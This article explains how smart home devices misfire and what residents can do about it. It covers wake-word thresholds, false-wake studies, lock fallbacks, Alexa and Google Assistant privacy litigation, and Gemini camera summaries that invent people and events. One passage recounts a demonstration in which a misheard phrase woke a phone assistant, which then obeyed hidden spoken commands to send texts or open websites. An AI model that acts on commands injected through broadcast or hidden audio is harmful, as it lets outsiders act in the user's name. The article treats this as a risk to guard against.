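# Manual overrides, PIN codes and escalation paths for smart home devices that act by mistake

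## How home devices make mistakes, and the ways to correct them

Smart home devices are household appliances that use sensors, software and usually an internet connection to do part of their work without anyone pressing a button. A smart lock can open as its owner's phone comes near. A security camera sends an alert when a person walks into view, a thermostat turns the heating down when the house empties, and a speaker with a voice assistant (such as Amazon's Alexa or Apple's Siri) starts to process speech after a set phrase, called the wake word. All of these devices rely on indirect evidence. A lock, for example, has only a phone's position and a radio signal from which to infer that the owner wants to come in. When the evidence is misleading, a door can open with nobody in front of it, or the heating can drop in a house full of people.

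Residents can contain such errors in several ways. A manual override stops or replaces the device's action, a PIN code can block an action until someone confirms it, and an escalation path passes the problem to someone who can act on it, such as a person at an alarm company. How well each of these works depends a good deal on how the error happened.

### From sensor to action

Apple's *Hey Siri*, an engineering article from 2017, describes how the iPhone of the time detected its wake word. The microphone takes 16,000 samples of sound per second, and software turns them into frames that each describe about a hundredth of a second. A neural network takes about twenty frames at a time and estimates the probability that they contain each of about twenty speech sounds. The software then adds up these estimates over time, in the order in which the sounds occur in "Hey Siri", to produce a score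 that is high when the right sounds came in the right order. If the score exceeds a set threshold, Siri wakes.

The other devices follow the same sequence of input, score, threshold and action, but with different parts. A Google Nest camera has an object detector that draws a box round each person, animal, vehicle or package in the picture (Grippi, *Ask a Techspert*, 2021). Detectors of this general type give each box a confidence score, and a high enough score triggers an alert.

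For a lock, the score can simply be a distance. *How Does Auto-Unlock Work?*, from the smart lock maker August, describes a phone app that switches to an Away state once the owner is more than 200 metres from home. When the owner comes back within that distance, the phone starts searching for the lock over Bluetooth, and the lock opens when the owner is 20 to 30 feet from the door. Nest thermostats use a similar feature. According to Google's *Learn more about Home/Away Assist*, the software switches the home between Home and Away based on motion and sound detected by the Nest products indoors and the position of household members' phones relative to a geofence, a boundary around the home.

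### Moving the threshold

Such a device can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or false accept, is a detection of something that is not there, such as a wake word nobody said or a dog mistaken for an intruder. A false negative, or false reject, is a failure to detect something that is there, such as the owner's fingerprint or a real break-in. Lowering the detection threshold makes the device accept weaker evidence, so it misses less but raises more false alarms. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Apple notes that, for a given detector, changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

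Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, measured two points on such a curve for YOLOv8n, a detector small enough to run on low-power cameras, using 4,306 test images with and without fire or smoke. Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, made a comparable measurement at Samsung for a check that runs after a voice assistant wakes and suppresses the answer if the wake seems accidental. Its score is the confidence that the wake was accidental, so raising the threshold suppresses fewer answers, and the errors move in the opposite direction from the fire detector's.

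| System | Threshold | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire camera (Sandireddy) | 0.25 | 2.4% of harmless images | 4.3% of fire and smoke images |
| Fire camera | 0.5 | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| Wake check (Saraswat and colleagues) | 0.85 | 45% of accidental wakes accepted | 21% of genuine requests suppressed |
| Wake check | 0.90 | 75% | 11% |
| Wake check | 0.95 | 97% | 0.2% |

The genuine requests in the table were hard ones, with problems such as background noise or cut-off audio. Even so, no threshold in the lower half keeps both errors low. More evidence can lower both. When Saraswat and colleagues gave the check a memory of earlier mistakes, inferred from reactions such as a user saying "stop", accepted accidents at the 0.90 threshold fell from 75% to 59% and suppressed requests from 11% to 7%, though the test included some of the cases used to build the memory. Apple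 added evidence by having a larger network recheck what a small one has let through. A server can still cancel the wake if it transcribes the phrase as, say, "Hey Seriously". A score just under the threshold also makes the phone more sensitive for a few seconds, so that a user who repeats the phrase gets an answer.

Designers often set a limit on either false alarms or misses and accept the resulting rate of the other. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, allowed a wake-word detector at most half a false alarm per hour and picked the threshold that missed least under that limit. On new recordings the detector missed 4.5% of wake words. The false alarms came from unbroken speech, so a house that is quiet most of the day would have fewer. A stricter limit on one error increases the other. To miss only 1% of fire and smoke images, Sandireddy had to accept false alarms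 on about 9% of the harmless ones. The same threshold can also produce different error rates in different products. At 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the fires and smoke, while a second detector, YOLOv5s, missed 8.4%.

With a lock, the threshold depends partly on the size of the home zone. August limits how small owners can make the zone, because a small one could cause false unlocks while they are at home. Presumably the phone's estimated position drifts out of a small zone and back in, and the app registers a return. Another lock maker, igloohome, suggests in *What is Auto Unlock?* trying a larger zone if the door opens unexpectedly. However, a larger zone can cause false negatives, because an owner who walks to a neighbour's house may never leave it, and the door then stays locked when they return.

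Whether a missed detection or a false one is worse depends on the consequences. *Experimental study on surveillance video-based indoor occupancy measurement with occupant-centric control* (2026) tested camera-based occupancy readings in a simulated heating and cooling controller. When the readings missed people, the controller cut back heating or cooling while the room was in use. Detecting people who weren't there would mostly have wasted energy.

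Some misses can't be fixed by changing the threshold. In Sandireddy's test, the worst misses, including tiny, distant fires, had a score of zero because the detector drew no box at all. Palm readers on locks have a similar problem because they use near-infrared light to detect vein patterns, and heavy dirt or grease blocks that light.

### Why most alerts about rare events are wrong

Error rates alone do not tell a resident how far to trust an alert. That also depends on the base rate, which is how often the thing to be detected occurs among all the events the device classifies. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct:

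$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of real events that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of all other events that it wrongly flags.

An invented example shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose a camera classifies a million events, and 100 of them (1 in 10,000) are real intruders. The detector catches 95% of the intruders, which produces 95 correct alerts. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 events, which adds 9,999 false alerts. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are correct, a precision of about 0.9%, even though the detector's error rates look low. Catching every intruder would raise precision only to 1.0%, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 9%. If 1 event in 100 were an intruder, about half of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

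Home sensors classify large numbers of events. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026), a system that watched for falls through low-resolution thermal video in an occupied home woke 38.4 times per camera-hour, which would be more than 900 times over a full day. Burglar alarms show how common false alarms can become as a result. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms* estimates that 94 to 98% of alarm calls to US police were false in the early 2000s.

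The rarity of real activity also makes cameras harder to train. Doorsteps and backyards are mostly quiet, so engineers have few examples to train on, and the Nest engineer whom Grippi interviewed gave this as one reason for alerts when nothing had happened. Owners can improve the base rate themselves. Google's *How Nest cameras detect sound and motion* describes activity zones, which limit recording to chosen parts of the picture, such as a path or a door. A zone that leaves out the street removes many harmless events, so precision should rise even though the detector hasn't changed.

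### Three sources of misfire

A misfire is an action or alert that the situation did not call for. The obvious cause is wrong detection. A T-shirt with a picture of a dog can set off an animal alert, according to Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection*, and one of the fire detector's most confident false alarms was a warm wall lamp in a bedroom. Voice assistants can also respond to words that sound like the wake word. In the recordings that Siegert collected for *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, "gecko" activated an Amazon speaker.

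A faulty rule or update can spoil a correct detection. In the fall detector, the fault suppressed alerts that were due. Its language model was instructed that a person who drops out of view has not had an observable fall. In tests with staged falls, the model missed 20 of 24 and rejected 17 of those 20 as out of view, though in 16 of them its own stated reason described the person losing balance or collapsing. Changing a threshold would not have helped, because the rule excluded evidence the model already had. Updates can also change rules without any action by the resident. August warns that every new version of a phone's operating system changes how its app works with Bluetooth and location services. After one round of fixes, existing users had to switch Auto-Unlock off and on again for the fixes to take effect.

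Devices also fail when a battery dies, a motor fails, a bolt jams, or the internet connection between an app and the device drops. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, notes that such failures can make it unclear who is responsible for the repair.

The source of a mistake determines which remedies can work. Raising a threshold will not free a jammed bolt, and a button in an app will not help when the fault is in the network.

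### Override, fallback and escalation path

An override is a control that lets a person stop, replace or reverse what a device is doing. For example, Google's manual switch between Home and Away lets a resident whose heating has dropped set the house to Home and stay warm while looking for the cause. Overrides are not always final. If someone at home sets the house to Away, the Nest products switch it back after about five minutes if they detect that people are still there. This is convenient for people who forget to change the setting, but less convenient for those who chose Away deliberately.

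A fallback is a second way to use a device when the normal way fails, such as a metal key for a lock whose battery is dead. Most current smart locks have a keyhole, including ten of the 12 in The Smart Home Hookup's *Ultimate Smart Lock Review 2026* (2026). One of the other two also had no keypad. A key can't stop a door from unlocking itself, so that problem needs an override, such as turning off Auto-Unlock.

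An escalation path is the series of steps by which an alert or complaint reaches a person who can act. In the United States, a monitored burglar alarm sends a signal to a monitoring company, which phones the owner. If nobody answers, or the person who answers gives the wrong code, the company calls the police.

### What happens when the power goes out

Designers have to decide in advance what state a device will end up in when it loses power. The two standard terms for this come from door hardware. The US National Institutes of Health bulletin *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) defines a fail-safe lock as one that unlocks when it loses power and a fail-secure lock as one that stays locked. Both terms describe whether the door is locked from the outside. Most electrified locks let people out freely in either case, as iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure*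 (2022) points out, so a fail-secure lock does not normally trap anyone inside.

Whether a lock should be fail-safe or fail-secure depends on the door. A fail-safe lock on a front door would let anybody in during a power cut, and NIH recommends fail-secure locks for most doors, with a key as a possible way in for emergency crews. Doors from a stairwell back onto the floors of a building need fail-safe locks, because people who meet smoke on the stairs must be able to leave them. A fail-safe lock also draws current the whole time it is locked, so it is poorly suited to battery power. The motorised deadbolts common in homes don't fit either category well, because the bolt stays where it was when the battery dies.

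For devices that don't control doors, "fail-safe" means that the device stops in a harmless state, and some devices have no such state. A heater that shuts off when its controls lose power cannot overheat the house, but shutting off is dangerous on a freezing night. A smoke detector that stops no longer protects anyone.

### Four questions to ask of a device

Since no default suits every device, a resident needs to know whether an error is recoverable and whether they can reach someone who can help. An error is recoverable if the people affected can notice, stop and reverse it before it does lasting harm. Korus-Du and colleagues call for something similar in home energy systems, "automation that remains visible and correctable".

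A Nest home can go into Away mode while people are inside, and they may notice the cold first. The app also keeps ten days of history, with reasons for some of the switches, but only the owner and members with full access can open it, so a guest with entry rights alone cannot find out what happened. Switching back to Home also requires the app, because the thermostat on the wall has no Home and Away setting. After that, people mostly have to wait for the rooms to warm up, which is a nuisance for a healthy adult and can be a health risk for a frail one. It is less clear whom to call if the cause might be the phone, the sensors, the boiler or the internet connection.

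If a smart lock unlocks a door by mistake at night, relocking it takes a second, but a sleeping household may not notice until morning. Locking the door then does not recover anything a thief has taken.

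## Voice assistants that wake or act by mistake

A false wake occurs when a voice assistant activates in response to a sound other than its wake word. People often don't notice, because the speaker stays silent and only a light comes on briefly. By the time the light goes off, the speaker has usually sent a second or more of household sound to its maker's servers, and nobody in the home can undo that. Published figures for how often false wakes happen range from nearly once an hour to about once a month.

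### From a sound to a recording

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, traced the process step by step in a first-generation Amazon Echo with software from October 2019. The exact settings are specific to that model and year, but a 2026 court ruling about Alexa still describes the same basic arrangement, with a detector in the speaker and further processing on Amazon's servers.

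The Echo's detector had to be small because the speaker had little computing power. The model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 MB but still used about half of the processor's time. The detector gave each sound a score between 0 and 1, and the speaker woke if the score was above 0.57. Scores between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as near misses, and the speaker neither lit up nor sent any audio. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or handling a call, presumably because a wake word is harder to pick out over other sound.

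Once a score passed the threshold, the light came on and the Echo began streaming audio to Amazon, starting from about half a second before the supposed wake word. A more powerful recogniser, which Amazon introduced on its servers in May 2017, then checked the same audio for the wake word. If it found none, the server sent the Echo a command to stop, and the light went off after a second or two. If it found the wake word, the server transcribed the words that followed, worked out an answer and sent it back as an audio file. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft all used this kind of server check.

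The server check can cancel the answer to a false wake, but it can't prevent the upload, because the server needs the audio to run the check. A cancelled upload contained at least one to two seconds of sound. If the server also accepted the false wake, the speaker could upload ten seconds or more. The servers accepted about half of the accidental triggers that Schönherr and colleagues found, though the share varied by wake word. Microsoft's servers accepted only 8 of 197 for its assistant Cortana. The iPhone detector described in the previous section avoids some of these uploads by running its second, larger network on the phone.

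Amazon used another method to keep its own advertisements from waking speakers in the homes where they played. The Echo stored 50 acoustic fingerprints, compact descriptions that let software recognise a particular recording. Amazon sent about 40 new ones every week, mostly for advertisements then on air, and kept a larger collection on its servers. If somebody said "Alexa" on live television, the servers received the same sound from many homes at once, and Amazon could stop all of those speakers.

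Fingerprints don't stop ordinary conversation from waking a device by mistake. Schönherr and colleagues also found that the Echo reported matches with advertisements that were not in the audio they played. They objected on privacy grounds as well, because the Echo reported its matches to Amazon, which could in principle use them to work out what a household watches.

### How often speakers wake by mistake

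The highest well-known figure for false wakes comes from *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020). The researchers played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television series, more than a million words, to smart speakers with Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft assistants, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, and the researchers counted a false wake if the exact wake word was missing from the subtitles between 20 seconds before and 20 seconds after.

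Their summary gives 0.95 false wakes per hour, or 1.43 per 10,000 words. These are the worst rates in the American test, and both come from one device, a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo", during the series *Riverdale*. It woke by mistake about ten times in 11 hours. Over all 12 series, the same speaker had 53 false wakes, or about 0.4 an hour. A third-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Alexa" stayed at or below 0.18 an hour on every series.

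Even 0.4 false wakes per hour is probably too high an estimate for one evening of television. Dubois and colleagues pooled the two American playings and counted each distinct false wake once, so the 53 false wakes took 268 hours of playing to collect. When they replayed the passages, the typical false wake recurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs.

Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers in a soundproof chamber, with light sensors taped over the indicator lights. They played 13 samples of 24 hours each, 312 hours in all, from television series, news broadcasts and collections of recorded speech. "Alexa" had 100 accidental triggers, "Computer" 80, "Amazon" 67 and "Echo" 43. Google's speaker had 23, Apple's nine and Cortana 198. About three quarters of the triggers for Amazon's and Google's speakers recurred in at least four of ten replays. These triggers seem much more regular than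 those Dubois and colleagues saw, probably in part because Schönherr and colleagues dropped any trigger they could not reproduce.

Many of the sounds resembled the wake word. "A lesson" woke Alexa, "commuter" woke an Echo set to "Computer", and "a city" woke Siri. Others are hard to explain. Dubois and colleagues often could not reproduce a false wake by reading the subtitle aloud, which suggests that the voice, accent, background music and room all contribute. Unclear or foreign speech seemed to raise the risk. *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, caused more false wakes per word than any other series, and the researchers suspect that people whose speech is harder for the software to recognize are recorded against their wishes more often at home. Noises other than speech rarely woke the speakers. About six hours of environmental noise triggered none of them in Schönherr and colleagues'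 test, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* did wake Alexa.

Figures from ordinary homes are much lower. They come from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in *Garner v. Amazon*, a lawsuit over Alexa recordings. An Alexa device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month, or nearly once per second, and about one decision in a million is a false wake. That works out to about 2.4 false wakes a month, in line with the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three per device. The order also gives a false-wake rate of about 1 in every 100 recordings.

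The detector can be wrong about one harmless sound in a million and still produce one false wake in every hundred recordings, because most sounds never trigger a recording. If 2.4 false wakes a month are 1% of a device's recordings, the device makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day, which is a believable number of requests for a household. On these assumptions, only about 1 decision in 10,000 concerns a real request, the same base rate as in the previous section's example of an imaginary camera looking for intruders. In that example 99% of the alerts were wrong, while here 99% of the recordings are right, because the camera wrongly flagged one harmless event in a hundred and this detector wrongly flags only one harmless sound in a million.

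| Source | Device and wake word | Sound | False wakes per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Echo Dot, 2nd generation, "Echo" | *Riverdale*, its worst series | 0.95 an hour |
| Dubois and colleagues | Same | All 12 series | 0.4 an hour |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Echo Dot, 3rd generation, "Alexa" | Five television series | 0.26 an hour |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Same | Dinner parties | 0.04 an hour |
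| U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington | Average Alexa device | Ordinary use | 1 to 3 a month |

### Why the figures differ

The most obvious reason for the difference is that the laboratory speakers had people talking at them almost all the time, whereas Amazon's average covers whole months, including nights, working days and devices that hardly anyone uses. One to three false wakes in a 720-hour month come to between 0.001 and 0.004 an hour.

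But silence may not account for the whole gap. At 0.26 false wakes an hour, a speaker would reach Amazon's monthly average after only four to 12 hours of television, and many living rooms have more than that in a week. The kind of speech also seems to matter. In Schönherr and colleagues' recordings of real dinner parties, 24 hours of audio woke Alexa once. At that rate, one to three false wakes would take 24 to 72 hours of conversation a month, or roughly one to two and a half hours a day. This fits the court's figure well, but a rate based on a single event is very uncertain, and the same recordings triggered the wake word "Amazon" ten times.

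The counts also differ in what they include. Both groups of researchers counted a false wake whenever a speaker lit up for no good reason, even if the server cancelled it a second later, but the court order does not define the term. If Amazon's figure leaves out the wakes that its servers cancelled, it omits about half of what the researchers counted. The figure could also be too low because Amazon has no subtitles to compare with its recordings, so a false wake that passes the server's check may look like a genuine request unless somebody reviews it.

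The monthly average is probably the better guide for a speaker in a quiet kitchen, but one next to a television that runs all evening may well wake by mistake more often. According to the court, Amazon internally called false wakes "exceedingly rare" but declined to describe them publicly as "very rare", because most people will eventually experience one.

### From a false wake to a wrong action

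More has to go wrong for a speaker to act by mistake than to record by mistake. The speaker's detector has to make an error, the server has to repeat it, and the words that follow have to pass for a request. Most conversation does not sound like a request to a speaker, so most false wakes should end without an action, but some do not. Schönherr and colleagues had their test equipment regularly play each speaker its wake word and then "stop", in case an earlier false wake had set it playing music or telling a joke.

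The same chain of steps that leads an assistant to tell an unwanted joke can also lead it to send a message to the wrong person, which is harder to undo. Schönherr and colleagues recount a 2015 demonstration by Vaidya and colleagues in which Google's assistant on a phone mistook "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google", then carried out spoken commands to send a text, call a number or open a website. The researchers supplied those commands on purpose, but in a home they could come from a television. Dubois and colleagues warn that an advertisement or online video could wake a speaker and give it orders without anyone in the room realising. A spoken PIN or a request for confirmation can still stop a risky command before the assistant carries it out.

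### What each control can still prevent

The controls on a smart speaker act at different times, and the later a control acts, the less it can undo.

A mute switch turns off the microphone so that no sound can wake the assistant, and anybody in the room can press it without an account or an app. But people can then no longer call the assistant from across the room, which is what they bought the speaker for. Residents therefore have to foresee which conversations they want to keep private, which is easy enough for a planned phone call to a doctor but not for an argument that starts in the kitchen.

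A sensitivity setting can also help prevent false wakes without turning the assistant off. Google introduced one in April 2020 that lets users make the speaker more or less responsive to its wake word. Lowering the sensitivity should reduce false wakes, but the speaker will also ignore more requests. Some speakers were already ignoring many uses of their wake word. In Dubois and colleagues' test, the word "computer" appeared 60 times in the subtitles, but woke an Echo set to that word only 12 times. The researchers took this as a sign that Amazon tries to filter out wake words in ordinary sentences.

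Amazon's customers can also change the wake word, but the two studies had opposite results for "Echo" and "Alexa". In Dubois and colleagues' test of a third-generation Echo Dot, "Echo" reached 0.56 false wakes an hour on its worst series, against 0.18 for "Alexa". Schönherr and colleagues found more than twice as many accidental triggers for "Alexa" as for "Echo" on the same model. The difference may be due to the choice of programmes or to software updates between the tests. Language also matters, as devices can easily mistake the German phrase "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts, for the wake word "Amazon". Residents can only try another word if the current one causes trouble.

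As of 2020, voice profiles on smart speakers personalised the answers but did not limit who or what could wake the device. Makers want visitors to be able to use a speaker, so speech from a television can also wake it.

A speaker's indicator light can alert people during a false wake. Schönherr and colleagues confirmed that their Echo sent microphone sound only while its light was on. Network traffic suggested the same for every other speaker except Xiaomi's, which appeared to upload sounds close to its wake word for a second check without turning on its light. Even a reliable light helps only if someone sees it. In Dubois and colleagues' test, the median false wake lasted no more than about four seconds on any speaker. In the longest tenth of false wakes, the light stayed on for at least ten seconds on Apple's HomePod and nine on Google's Home Mini. That is long enough to capture several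 sentences of a private conversation, but people with their backs to the speaker could still miss the light.

The word "stop" takes effect at about the same time or slightly later. The Echo detected it with the same small model as the wake word, and saying it interrupts whatever the assistant is doing. It is a good override for unwanted music or a long answer but a poor one for an unwanted recording, because a resident will usually say it only after the speaker has made a noise, and by then the server has received and transcribed the sound.

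The last step is to delete the recordings. In 2020 Amazon and Google let users delete single recordings, a range of dates or everything, or have recordings expire after three or 18 months. Apple only let users delete everything. The Alexa history marked some entries as "Audio was not intended for Alexa", so owners could check it for false wakes they had missed. Amazon's and Google's histories were nearly complete, because when Dubois and colleagues filmed the speakers, the footage matched the companies' logs on more than 96% of false wakes. Four false wakes caught on camera were missing from the logs, and network traffic indicated that the speaker had sent audio in three of them.

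Deleting a recording does not undo any use already made of it. In the summer of 2019, news media reported that the companies' employees were listening to some recordings to transcribe them, and many companies paused the practice after the outcry. The plaintiffs in *Garner* also allege that Amazon had trouble carrying out deletion requests and kept the transcripts when customers deleted the audio. The court assumed these allegations were true when considering Amazon's motion, but has made no finding on them.

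Anyone in the room can wake an Alexa device without signing in, but the recordings are stored in the account of the person who registered it. A guest, child or partner may therefore be unable to see or delete recordings of themselves. American courts have had to decide what the companies owe these people.

### What the courts have decided

The plaintiffs in *Garner* either registered an Alexa device themselves or live with one that somebody else registered. In its order of 31 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the registrants' claim that Amazon had deceived consumers. Amazon had told customers during registration that false wakes happen. In the court's view, Amazon's explanation of how they happen implied that a household that included someone named Alexa or owned a Lexus might have them every day.

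The court was willing to assume that Amazon had misled users about its handling of false-wake recordings in earlier years and its promise to delete recordings on request. The claim still failed because the plaintiffs could not connect these statements to any harm. No human reviewer had listened to their false-wake recordings, none of them said they had tried to delete a recording, and they offered no evidence that they had read the statements.

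Three plaintiffs in the second group did better and can continue with claims under federal wiretapping law and the laws of Washington, Florida and Maryland. Amazon argued that people who use a speaker consent to being recorded. The court accepted this for commands, since an assistant can't answer without recording the question, but rejected it for false wakes, which capture conversations that people meant to keep within the household. The plaintiffs have not won yet, because it is still undecided whether Amazon intercepted the conversations intentionally, which they must show under federal law, and whether they should have known that this could happen.

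The Washington plaintiff can only rely on recordings from before the lawsuit began in 2021. After that date she knew about false wakes and kept living with the device, so the court held that she had consented to them. At least under Washington law, residents who learn about the problem and leave the speaker plugged in can lose their claim, even if the speaker belongs to someone else in the home.

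Amazon denies the accusations. In a 2024 filing, it said it had never exploited the audio from the plaintiffs' accidental activations or had people review it, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. In July 2025, the court certified a class of registered users for the consumer claim. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025) reports that Amazon asked an appeals court to review that decision. In April 2026, the users asked the district court to reinstate the claim, arguing that the court had ignored competing evidence. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May.

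Apple and Google settled similar cases, so no court decided whether either company had broken the law. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in December 2024, according to Internet Retailing's *Google settles Google Assistant privacy lawsuit for US$68 million*. Google agreed to pay $68 million in January 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026), users had complained, among other things, that they received targeted advertising after their phones misheard them. Google denies all the allegations.

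The Google settlement covers two groups, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*. The first is people who bought a Google-made device between May 2016 and March 2026. The second is users and members of their households whose communications were obtained by Google Assistant through a false wake (a "False Accept" in the notice) or disclosed by Google to an outside reviewer. Household members thus qualify even if they never had an account.

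Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, puts the expected payments at roughly $18 to $56 for buyers and $2 to $10 for people in the privacy group. The difference reflects how the two groups had fared earlier in court. In 2022 the court let the buyers proceed as a class on claims of breach of contract and unfair competition, but refused to certify a class of people with false-accept recordings. In *Garner*, by contrast, the device owners' claim was dismissed, while some of their housemates are still in court.

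A federal judge gave final approval to the Google settlement on 13 October 2026 and overruled seven objections. About 1.49 million people had filed claims, and the lawyers receive $22.7 million of the fund plus $1 million in costs. As of Rijo's report on 19 October, the lawyers still had to submit a proposed judgment, and nobody gets paid until the court enters it.

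## Cameras that report what did not happen

Home security cameras used to label their recordings with a few fixed words, such as "motion" or "person". Several makers have since added software that writes a sentence about each clip, and Google's also writes a summary of the day. This saves people from watching hours of footage, but the sentences sometimes describe people, animals and actions that the camera did not record. Such mistakes are easier to correct than a false wake because the recording shows what happened. However, someone still has to watch the recording, which the sentences were meant to make unnecessary.

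### From labels to sentences

The simplest cameras send an alert when enough of the picture changes. Object detectors, such as the one in Google's Nest cameras, limit alerts to people, animals, vehicles and packages. Newer software uses a vision-language model, which takes images from the clip and generates text about them piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time. *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini* announced that Google would bring its Gemini models to the home, starting with cameras and automation. According to Google's release notes (2026), a preview of camera history search followed in November 2024 and a redesigned app with Gemini in October 2025.

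Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* lists four features: a description of each recorded event, a short version of it in the phone alert, an evening summary called Home Brief, and a search box called Ask Home. All four require the more expensive of Google's two subscriptions. The older detector still runs first, so a phone may show "Person seen", which the app later replaces with something like "Person rides bike outside". The software can also mention nine kinds of sound, including breaking glass, screaming and gunshots, but only if something in the picture has already started a recording.

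A detector with four labels can go wrong in only a few ways, but a sentence such as "a person in a teal jacket left the house" can be wrong about the number of people, the colour of the jacket or the direction of travel. A detector also produces a score that designers can compare with a threshold. The resident sees no score with the sentence, so a guess looks the same as a certainty.

### What reviewers saw

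Google released the features as "early access", a trial for people who opt in, and several journalists tried them at home. For Gizmodo's *Google Nest Cam Outdoor (2025) Review*, a reviewer pointed a camera at a backyard for a week. Alerts arrived within ten seconds, and the camera was generally good at detecting people and animals. Most of the errors were in what the software added to these detections. The reviewer for the technology site 9to5Google had a similar experience using Gemini with several Nest devices for about two weeks in late 2025.

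| Description | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A person left the house | Someone opened the door to let the dogs out | Gizmodo |
| A black cat ran to the house and sat by the door | It was the reviewer's dog | Gizmodo |
| The reviewer loaded a bicycle into the car | The object was a disc golf cart, and he did not load a bicycle | 9to5Google |
| The reviewer's wife put a package on the porch | She took out the trash | 9to5Google |
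| The reviewer used a rake | He used a leaf blower, which an earlier description had right | 9to5Google |

The software also got difficult things right. It recognised that the 9to5Google reviewer was cooking chicken and identified the make and model of both family cars, though it sometimes called his blue car grey. In SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?*, a reviewer asked about deliveries and dog walks and found few errors, although the answers were slow. On Halloween, that reviewer received the alert "Person in grim reaper costume walks by". Residents therefore can't identify the false descriptions just by looking for strange ones, especially since many of the false ones are ordinary.

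These tests do not give an error rate, because each covers one household for a short time and none of the reviewers counted how many descriptions were right. A larger test, *SmartHome-Bench* (2025), used 1,203 videos from home cameras in seven categories, such as wildlife, baby monitoring and care of older people. It found significant limits in the ability of the models of the time to detect unusual events. Splitting the task into a chain of steps, including one in which the model reviews its own answer, improved detection accuracy by 11.62%.

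Similar mistakes continued in 2026. In May, Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* reported on an Australian user whose cameras kept identifying cats as raccoons, which do not live in Australia. Knowing the home's location would have ruled this out. Google's voice assistant was already using the home's address for weather and local news by March, so this information was available, at least to another part of the system.

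### Names that nobody entered

Gemini names people using Familiar Faces, an older Google feature that compares a face in the picture with a library of faces from earlier recordings. This feature can fail to recognise somebody. In a week of use, Gemini correctly identified Gizmodo's reviewer a few times and otherwise described the reviewer only as "a person".

Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025) collected several Reddit users' reports of Google Home misidentifying people or describing events that had not happened. One user read that "Michael" had taken out the trash, but nobody of that name lived there and the user had taken it out himself. A man who lived alone appeared in his daily summary as a woman named Sarah. A third user's summary said that his friend David had visited and vacuumed the living room, but David had not come over and nobody had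 vacuumed.

Nobody has verified these reports. If they are accurate, the name Michael can't have come from confusing two faces in the library, because the user said he had never entered that name. One commenter suggested that the language model had made up a name to fit the sentence, which is plausible given how such models generate text. Google told Android Authority that it was "investing heavily" in better identification and would use people's corrections, but did not explain where the names came from.

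Google has since changed how it identifies people. In December 2025 it improved the quality of the face library, which had sometimes included blurred or partial faces. According to *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026), Google began updating the library automatically with recent examples in June 2026. For subscribers to the Advanced plan, the software also started to use clothing and other signals when a face is hidden. This should help identify a resident who is walking away from the camera. But clothing is weaker evidence than a face, and a visitor who borrows a coat could be recorded under the owner's name. For a resident who wants to know who was in the house, a wrong name is worse than "a person", which at least shows that the visitor hasn't been identified.

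### How a daily summary adds errors of its own

Gizmodo's reviewer published the full Home Brief for one Wednesday. It listed a black cat running to the house, "several dogs" coming along the path, a person in a teal jacket leaving and someone with a backpack going in. For the evening, it listed "multiple instances of people exiting" and a person carrying a box who sat down to look into it before somebody in a hoodie arrived. The reviewer thought it made the house sound under siege. In fact, there were two dogs and no black cat, the jacket and the backpack belonged to the same person, and nobody sat down or looked in the box, which was on its way to the recycling bin.

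The cat is a misidentification that the summary repeated, and the pause to look into the box seems to be invented. The extra people have a different cause. "A person in a teal jacket left" and "someone with a backpack entered" can both describe their clips correctly, but the software combines them in the summary without recognising that both refer to the same person. More accurate descriptions of single clips would not fix this, because the software has to connect people across clips.

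Even small error rates add up over a day. If each description is correct with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the probability that a summary of $n$ events contains no error is

$$P(\text{no error}) = p^n$$

If a summary covers 20 events and each description has a 95% chance of being right, only about 36% of summaries would be free of errors. At 99%, the figure is about 82%. Real errors are not independent, since a camera that mistakes a dog for a cat in the morning will probably do so again in the evening. This concentrates errors in certain homes, and one household may get an accurate summary most days while another has the same animal misidentified every day.

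### When a description hides something important

A false report of a burglar is alarming, but it prompts the resident to check the clip, which a false report of gardening does not. 9to5Google recounts a test by the news site The Verge in which the homeowner carried a shotgun past a camera and Gemini described it as a "garden tool". Gemini also left a knife out of a summary. The 9to5Google reviewer had noticed that descriptions tended to become vague when an object was hard to identify, and wanted a security camera to describe guns and knives better.

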